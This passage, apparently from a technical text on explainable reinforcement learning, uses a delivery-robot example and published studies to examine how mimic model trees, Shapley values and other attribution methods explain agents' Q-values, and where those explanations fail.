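In region 1, recorded states that differ by one unit of charge differ in value by 2 on average. In region 2 their values don't differ, because the extra kilometre cancels the extra charge. The battery's weight of 2 is correct in both regions, but it describes a change in charge at a fixed distance, which may seldom occur in region 2.

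The weights themselves diverge if the formula leaves distance out, as lasso might. The battery's weight then absorbs part of the effect of distance:

new weight = w_b + w_d × (average change in d per unit of b)

This is 2 + (−2) × 0 = 2 in region 1 and 2 + (−2) × 1 = 0 in region 2. So weights from two leaves are comparable only if the leaves' formulas use the same features or the missing features have no effect.

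Standardising also has a problem when features are correlated, a point Gelman credits to Bring (1994). The usual standard deviation describes all of a feature's variation, but a weight describes the effect of changing that feature while the others stay fixed. If the battery in region 2 has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.9 with distance, its standard deviation at a fixed distance is 3 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.3. Region 2's score in the first table would then drop from 3 to 1.3, which is below region 1's score if the features are uncorrelated in region 1.

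Soemers and colleagues note that correlations can also change during training because the agent's policy changes. An LMUT that learns from recorded training experience may have some leaves filled mostly with data from early play and others with data from late play. Printing the main correlations next to each region's weights would at least warn the reader.

### When values and gaps differ in size

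A contribution large enough to decide the choice in one region can make no difference to the choice in another. Suppose the battery contributes 8 to a contrast in region 1, where the chosen action leads by 40, and 2 to a contrast in region 2, where the chosen action leads by 1. Without the battery's contribution, the lead in region 1 would still be 32, but the lead in region 2 would be −1, and the agent would choose differently there.

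Dividing the contribution by the lead gives 0.2 and 2, which reflects this difference, but the ratio becomes very large near a tie, where a wrong choice loses little value. Reporting the contribution and the lead separately is therefore better.

Discounting also changes the size of the weights. Suppose one unit of battery charge adds 4 to a reward that the agent is about to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same unit adds only 4 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.49 to the Q-value 20 steps earlier. The weight on charge is therefore much smaller in the earlier region, although charge has the same effect on the eventual reward. If the delay is roughly known, dividing the weight by the total discount over that delay, here 0.9²⁰, recovers the effect.

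### One function, several partitions

Suppose delivering is worth 20 when the battery level b is above 3 and the customer is within 5 km, and 5 + b otherwise. One tree tests the battery first, so a state with a battery level of 2 and a customer 8 km away falls in a leaf that covers battery levels from 0 to 3. Another tree tests the distance first and puts the same state in a leaf that covers battery levels from 0 to 10.

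Both trees compute the same function, and the battery's weight in this state is 1 in both. But if all states are equally common, the weight times the standard deviation is 0.87 in the first tree and 2.89 in the second. The regional averages and variances also differ.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how common such duplicates are. For each of four datasets, they listed all the small classification trees that scored nearly as well as the best one, then counted how many distinct functions those trees represented.

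| Dataset | Near-best trees | Different functions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Most of the trees were duplicates, but on three of the datasets over a thousand different functions remained, and their scores differed little.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two trees are equivalent, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the trees. The algorithm checks every pair of paths, one from each tree, that a single input could follow, and looks for different predictions. For trees with linear leaves, the same check could compare the formulas of any two leaves that a single input could reach.

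Differences between non-equivalent trees are a more serious problem. Suppose a network's Q-value for delivering is 0.2b², where b is the battery level, and all battery levels from 0 to 10 are equally common. A tree with two linear leaves can split at 4.5 or 5.5, and by symmetry the two trees fit equally well.

| | Split at 4.5 | Split at 5.5 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
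| Battery's weight at a charge of 5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Effect of raising the charge from 2 to 8 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 12 |

At a charge of 5, one tree gives the battery more than two and a half times the weight the other does, and neither weight is close to the network's slope. Yet the two trees predict nearly the same effect for a large change.

### How much trees change on retraining

*Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability* describes this problem in a factory where engineers used decision trees to find the causes of low yield. New batches of data from the same process sometimes produced radically different trees, so the engineers lost confidence in the trees even when they were demonstrably accurate.

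A mimic tree has an advantage here because the original model can label as many new inputs as needed, but that alone may not make the tree stable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) imitated the same random forest 100 times, and with a fixed sample size almost every six-layer tree had a unique structure. When the algorithm kept requesting labels until one split was clearly better than the alternatives, a few structures dominated. Even so, a six-layer tree can have 31 splits, and if each independently has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole structure recurs only about 20% of the time (0.95³¹).

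*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) also found that larger samples made mimic models more repeatable, but on breast cancer data its method did not seem to make trees with a maximum depth of seven more stable. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), trees trained on half of the data from a sarcoma study differed considerably from trees trained on all of it. A method designed to keep successive trees similar reduced these differences.

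Trees with linear leaves have the same problem. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms over 100 simulated datasets. One algorithm, SLIM, chooses the split that most reduces the error of the linear formulas on both sides. When it imitated a model with a smooth interaction between two features, one setting produced trees with 2 to 14 leaves. The trees explained 98% of the model's variance on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points.

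The choice of algorithm also mattered. In another simulation, two features defined four subgroups with different slopes. SLIM and GUIDE split on those two features and needed only four leaves at the setting the researchers examined most closely. The other two algorithms, MOB and CTree, tended to split on a third feature, the one whose slope varied. They needed many more leaves and still fitted worse, so in this case fidelity did help identify the better partition.

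Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of simplifying a random forest in 11 simulated settings and on 67 datasets. For classification, a rule-extraction method called inTrees performed best overall on the real datasets. But in the simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree came closest to using the same variables as the forest. They conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

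Anyone interpreting an LMUT's weights can fit the tree several times on fresh samples and record the weights that apply in a few chosen states. If a weight ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across fits, they should report that range. A tree with fewer splits is more likely to keep the same structure from fit to fit, but it usually has lower fidelity.

### Comparisons that hold up

We can avoid most of these problems by comparing the weights of a single feature across regions, as long as the feature is in the same units, the formulas include the same other features, and the weights are stable. For the contrast between delivering and charging, an extra unit of charge is worth 3.5 on a low battery and nothing on a high one. This difference is in units of reward and doesn't depend on how often the robot visits either region.

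It is often more useful to state a specific change and calculate its effect with the whole Q-function. Here is the effect of losing two units of charge when the customer is 2 km away:

| Battery falls | Change in deliver minus charge |
|---|---|
| From 8 to 6 | 0 |
| From 4 to 2 | −9 |
| From 2.5 to 0.5 | −7 |

The largest effect occurs where the battery crosses the split. Gelman lists comparisons between two chosen values, such as a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, as an alternative to standardising, but notes that they are hard to automate because somebody has to choose the values. That is also their strength, because the reader can see what the number measures. Both states must be possible, and the change between them should be large compared with any uncertainty about where the split lies.

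Comparing features measured in different units, such as charge and kilometres, also requires a common unit. King imagines a study in which each weekly apple reduces a person's visits to the doctor by 1.5 a year and each orange by 0.25. An apple has the larger effect, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent on oranges saves 5 visits, compared with 3 for a dollar spent on apples. The robot's owner could similarly compare the reward gained by spending the same sum on a larger battery or on a depot closer to customers.

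### Finding regions where effects are consistent

A tree like LMUT chooses its regions to predict Q-values. Another group of methods looks for regions in which each feature has a consistent effect, then reports one effect per region. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduce a method of this kind called GADGET:

1. For each record, it varies one feature, keeps the others fixed, and plots the model's output as a curve.
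2. It centres the curves so that only their shapes matter, and measures how far they lie from their average.
3. It tries splits on other features as well as this one, and chooses the split that brings the curves closest to their averages on both sides.
4. It repeats the process inside each new region until a further split would gain too little.

In one test, the slope of x₁ was +3 when x₃ was positive and −3 otherwise. The average curve for a neural network trained on these data was almost flat, as if x₁ had no effect. GADGET split the data once, at about x₃ = 0, and recovered both slopes.

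GADGET would make no splits for the delivery robot. Distance has the same effect on each action's value at every battery level, so one curve for the battery, including its jump at 3, and one line for distance describe each Q-value completely. An LMUT needs two regions for the same function because its formulas are linear. A tree can therefore have many leaves even when the features' effects depend little or not at all on one another.

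When features are correlated, the version of GADGET that varies one feature alone can split on the wrong feature, because it may create impossible records. When x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9, its first split for the neural network was on the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs. A version that adds up small changes around the observed values split on the right feature first in every run. But in a different test with five true regions, that version tended to produce too many, with a median of seven for one model and nine for another.

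Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the idea to correlations. Their method looks for regions where two explanations of the same model agree. If it compares a measure that ignores interactions with one that includes them fully, the splits reduce interactions. If it compares a measure that ignores correlations with one that accounts for them, the splits reduce correlations. The table shows the disagreement that remained for a model of hourly bicycle rentals, as a percentage of the disagreement before any split:

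| Source of disagreement | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, in effect curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions, in importance scores | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Correlations, in effect curves | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Correlations, in importance scores | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Three levels give at most eight regions, and the researchers measured the disagreement on data not used to choose those regions. The regions also made sense. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that a single curve for the hour of the day obscures. After the early morning, the year mattered more than temperature on working days but less than temperature on other days.

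Ordinary Shapley values mix the weights of different regions. Suppose a function equals x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise, with every feature spread evenly from −1 to 1. In a state where x₆ is negative, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.75x₁ and that of x₃ is 0.25x₃, although x₃ has no effect there. This happens because Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be revealed. In half of those orders, x₃ comes before x₆, when either formula might still apply. Amoukou and Brunel developed R-LOCO to avoid this mixing. It scores each feature by how much worse each prediction becomes without it, groups records with similar scores, and averages the scores within each group.

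x₃ gets nonzero importance because the baseline includes all states. This is a fault if the reader wants the active formula's weights. If the baseline included only states from the same region, x₃'s importance would be zero.

Amoukou and Brunel tested how well several methods identified the two active features in this function. R-LOCO found 97% of them, while LIME, which fits a linear formula around a single state, found 53% and Shapley values found 41%. Ranking the exact Shapley values by absolute size should find about 80%, so the 41% may partly reflect how the researchers estimated or ranked them. The test also favours regional averages, because x₁ counts as active even in a state where its value, and so its contribution, is close to zero.

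The software package *Effector* (2024) reports how much individual effects vary around each feature's average curve and uses this to decide which features are worth splitting into regions. For a Q-function, an analyst could apply it to the difference between two actions' Q-values, so that effects shared by both actions don't influence the choice of regions.

These methods work best when effects change abruptly. If the effect of rotation speed changes gradually with the pole's angle, no small set of regions will give it a constant slope within each region. GRANITE can then keep the interaction between the two features and show it as a surface, splitting only to remove more complicated interactions. But its regions also come from a tree, so an analyst still has to check that they reappear when the method runs on a new sample.

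## Testing whether the explanations predict what the agent does

A mimic tree can match a network closely and keep the same regions on every new sample, yet its explanations may still be wrong about the network or useless to the person who reads them. Someone who shows an operator the robot's weights could be claiming that:

- the arithmetic about the mimic is correct
- the explanation is true of the original network
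- the explanation helps the operator to do something.

Each claim needs its own test.

### Checking the arithmetic

For delivering in state A, the intercept of 20 and the contributions of +4 and −4 must add up to the tree's output of 20. If the customer moves 1 km further away, the output must fall by 2. A computer can run both checks on every explanation, without the network or a human judge. The checks catch programming errors, such as taking the weights from the wrong leaf.

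This kind of check exposes a gap in the feature-importance shares used to explain the docking ship. If a leaf holds only a constant, every weight is zero and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* that their method then gives no explanation for that region.

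### Changing a feature and running the network

To test whether an explanation is true of the network, we can use the mimic to predict what the agent would do if a feature changed, then change that feature and run the network to check the prediction.

Suppose the robot's network values delivering with the two-unit formula from earlier, 10 + 2 max(0, b − 3) − 4 max(0, d − 0.5b), and values charging at 14 + 0.5b − 1.5d everywhere. The mimic uses the robot's usual formulas. The table shows deliver minus charge for state A and four changed versions of it:

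| Change to state A | Mimic | Network | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Battery from 8 to 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Battery from 8 to 4 | 5 | −1 | No |
| Battery from 8 to 2 (state B) | −4 | −6 | Yes |
| Distance from 2 to 10 km | 1 | −7 | No |

The mimic and the network make the same choices in states A and B, so comparing only those choices would not show that they start charging under different conditions. The mimic starts charging when the battery falls to 3, while the network starts at about 4.7. In state A, the network charges once the customer is more than 7.2 km away, but the mimic doesn't charge at any distance up to 10 km.

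One large change is therefore a weak test. A better test uses several sizes of change, especially near the point where the mimic predicts a switch, and only states that can occur. The mimic's success rate should also be compared with that of always predicting "no change", which will be high if most changes leave the network's choice as it was.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a related test on Pac-Man in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In 6,000 states, they altered everything at a given distance from Pac-Man and checked whether the network chose a different move. Distant features had very little effect on the choice, yet some attribution maps gave distant food and ghosts very high scores. Those maps were a poor guide to the next move, even if the distant features mattered to the predicted reward.

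The test also depends on what counts as the agent's behaviour. When one of the docking ship's thrusters produces no force, its angle has no effect, so even a perfect explanation of the angle would not help explain how the ship moves. Different thruster settings can also push the ship in the same way. Gjærum and colleagues therefore compared the total force and turning moment produced by the tree and the network, as well as their separate outputs.

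### Rebuilding actions from attributions

If attributions contain the reasons for a choice, we should be able to recover the choice from them. Chen and Wang's team turned this idea into a test:

1. For each feature, such as a piece of food, find the action for which that feature has the highest attribution.
2. Count this as the feature's vote, and ignore features beyond a certain distance from the agent.
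3. Take the action with the most votes as the reconstructed action.
4. Calculate agreement, the share of states in which the reconstructed action matches the network's choice.

They applied the test to five attribution methods: SARFA, three methods based on gradients (how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in its input), and occlusion, which blanks out one feature and measures the change in the output.

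| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid of objects | 66% | 52% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, screen images | 40% | 34% | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 35% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| Breakout | 46% | 34% | 44% | 30% | 38% |

The grid version of Pac-Man has four moves, so guessing would be expected to score 25%, and the gradient methods did little better. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the distance limit that gave the highest agreement.

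However, the voting rule itself may cause a low score. In the robot's state A, the battery adds 4 to the value of both actions, so its vote is tied. Distance subtracts 4 from delivering and 3 from charging, so it votes for charging. The reconstructed action is to charge, but the robot delivers. Every contribution is correct, but the vote fails because it leaves out the intercepts and the sizes of the contributions. In Pac-Man, the scores in the table also use only the food's votes, so they don't account for a ghost that forces a move.

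For a linear formula, we can add up each action's contributions and intercept instead of counting votes. This gives 20 for delivering and 15 for charging, which are the mimic's Q-values. The reconstructed action is then the mimic's choice, so the test only compares the mimic's choices with the network's. Action reconstruction is more informative for methods that produce scores without a formula.

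Chen and Wang's team also used agreement to follow an agent's training. They compared networks that won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their Pac-Man games. Votes based on ghosts matched the moves of the network that never won about as well as those of the stronger networks. Votes based on scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for points, matched more closely in networks that won more often. They conclude that the agent learned to survive before it learned to win.

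Attributions sometimes match the agent's actions even though they explain only a prediction. Beechey and colleagues describe a dice game in which a die's contribution to the predicted return is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls that die. Their grid example shows that this doesn't hold in general, because the row changes the predicted return but never the action.

### Model trees and SHAP on ships

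Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have used model trees and SHAP to explain networks that steer ships. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), a master's thesis, concludes that the two methods' explanations "appear comparable". This conclusion describes a resemblance, not how often the explanations agree. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applies model trees, SHAP and LIME to the docking network and discusses how well each suits the task.

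Speed is a clearer argument for trees. In their first docking paper, Gjærum and colleagues warn that SHAP and LIME can require too much computation for robots that need explanations in real time. The docking network has nine inputs, which gives 512 combinations of known and unknown features. With 100 baseline states, an exact SHAP calculation could need 51,200 runs of the network per explanation, although approximations need fewer. The best tree in the later docking paper has 312 leaves, and it takes at most 12 tests to find the right leaf and then five short formulas to evaluate.

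Most of the work comes earlier, when the researchers build the tree. *Machine learning in robotics*, a doctoral thesis on these trees, reports that they can produce attributions and counterfactual explanations in real time, but that these explanations are valid only to the extent that the tree resembles the network.

Agreement between SHAP and a tree does not show that either explains the network correctly. When applied to the tree itself, within one region and with the same mean as the baseline, SHAP gives the same contributions as the tree's formula, even if the tree copies the network poorly.

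Agreement is stronger evidence if we apply SHAP directly to the network. Even then, both methods may depend on the same recorded states and miss the same unusual situations. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because the docking shares measure each feature from zero, while SHAP usually measures it from an average.

Gjærum and colleagues point out that the attributions would be guaranteed correct if the tree replaced the network, because the tree would then be controlling the ship. But the network docked better than their trees, and the attributions would still leave out the tree's splits.

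### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even a perfect calculation on the original network can leave some questions unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and that output's baseline average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

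SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. To see the problem, suppose two networks value delivering using the battery alone, and the baseline is a charge of 2:

| Battery | 2 (baseline) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Second network | 6 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

At a charge of 5, both networks give a value of 10, which is 4 above the baseline. Any complete method must therefore give the battery +4 in both cases. But one more unit of charge raises the value in the first network and lowers it in the second, so we can't tell from the +4 whether more charge would help.

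The theorem extends this to any feature and any two behaviours near a given state, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary on both sides of its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range we are asking about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition.

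Someone then sees only the attributions for that state and has to decide which of the two behaviours the model has. The worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, which is the same total that tossing a coin achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical questions. The first, known as recourse, is whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not increase it. The second is whether the output responds to a feature at all, which matters if the model is supposed to ignore that feature. A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output.

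These are worst-case results, but the problem also appears on average. For one family of simple curves, the researchers prove that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and varied each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

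### Reading the formula instead

Each network in the battery example could be written as a tree with two linear leaves, split at a charge of 4. A reader of the leaf formulas would see a weight of +1 in one tree and −1 in the other, so they would know whether more charge helps. This information is lost only when someone condenses the formulas into a single score relative to a distant baseline.

For a larger change, we can find the region that contains the new state and apply that region's formula. If the question concerns a choice between two actions, we do this for both and compare the results. The answers are exact for the mimic. For a ReLU network, the formula for the current on-off pattern is exact until the pattern changes.

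Beyond that point, we can run the network on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, because a narrow spike could otherwise fall between the tested values. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features. The test detects an effect over 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. A model tree's output can jump, so it has no limit on steepness, but the tree lists its splits, so we don't need to search for them.

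The theorem still allows many useful explanations. It doesn't apply to a model that is known to be linear, where the usual methods recover the behaviour exactly. It also doesn't apply to gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Shapley values can still divide the difference between an output and its baseline among the features, though that is a separate task from predicting what would happen next.

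The theorem also assumes that the reader has attributions for only one state. In the battery example, computing attributions again at a charge of 6 would give +5 for the first network and +3 for the second, which would reveal the direction. But running each network at a charge of 6 would show this more simply.

### Whether visible weights help people

Even exact weights may not help the person who sees them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

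In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment. The two models also gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

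After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the new apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of those two had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the two extra bathrooms.

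The visible weights had different effects on different tasks:

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were significantly better at guessing its output than the other groups.
- **Following the model.** On ordinary apartments, they stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Participants would have done better on average by simply accepting the model's price.
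- **Catching its mistakes.** On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes.

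Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout of the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown. The result supports their explanation and suggests that a robot's display should flag unusual states as well as show weights.

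In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. A model tree would give people even more to follow, since it adds splits and a separate formula for each action.

The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, so the results may not carry over to engineers. The researchers themselves used the weights to find the model's weakness. They saw how much each bathroom added to the predicted price and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. The hockey experts who spotted the implausible role of event duration were also looking for faults, and they had time to think.

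### Displays for developers and sailors

Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for two kinds of user. Developers can study a simulated docking at leisure, so theirs plots every feature's share at every step, along with the ship's state and actions. Shading marks where the tree's actions differ from the network's, so developers can see when the explanation may be wrong.

A sailor on a real ship may have only moments to decide whether to take over. The display shows the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and combines the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading. Each feature's score is the sum of the absolute values of its shares for the five thruster settings.

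This is quicker to read, but the absolute values hide the direction of each effect. A sailor who sees a high score for obstacles can't tell whether the obstacle is increasing or reducing the ship's thrust. The five settings also count equally, even the angle of a thruster that is producing no force. Gjærum and colleagues say users still need to evaluate both displays, so the designs are not yet evidence that the explanations help.

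### Recent studies of explanations of agents

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one to eat dots, one to hunt energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four types of explanation and picked the agent's goal from these four.

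| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA map of important features | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Participants who saw SARFA's maps did no better than guessing at identifying the agent's goal, and for every goal their most common answer was wrong. For instance, many participants mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. A map can show that a ghost matters to the agent without showing whether the agent is avoiding it or heading for it. Signed contributions would at least separate features that favour an action from those that count against it, but this study did not test them.

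SARFA's maps did help players find strong moves in the earlier chess study. The two results are compatible because finding the next move and identifying a long-term goal are different tasks.

Testing people shows whether they understood an explanation more reliably than asking them. Towers and colleagues found that participants' accuracy did not correlate with how well they said they understood an explanation or how easy they found the task. More confident answers were less likely to be correct when participants were given the descriptions of the next action.

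Other recent studies use tasks closer to an operator's work. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had caused it to act unexpectedly. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of them to receive explanations and 33 to go without. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could improve the later predictions, a problem that random assignment to separate groups avoids.

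The second study also asks participants to spot false statements in the explanations. A study of mimic trees could do the same by including states such as a battery of 4 with a customer 2 km away, where the tree predicts that the robot will deliver but the network makes it charge. An operator who has learned only to repeat the tree's predictions would be wrong about what the robot does in that state.
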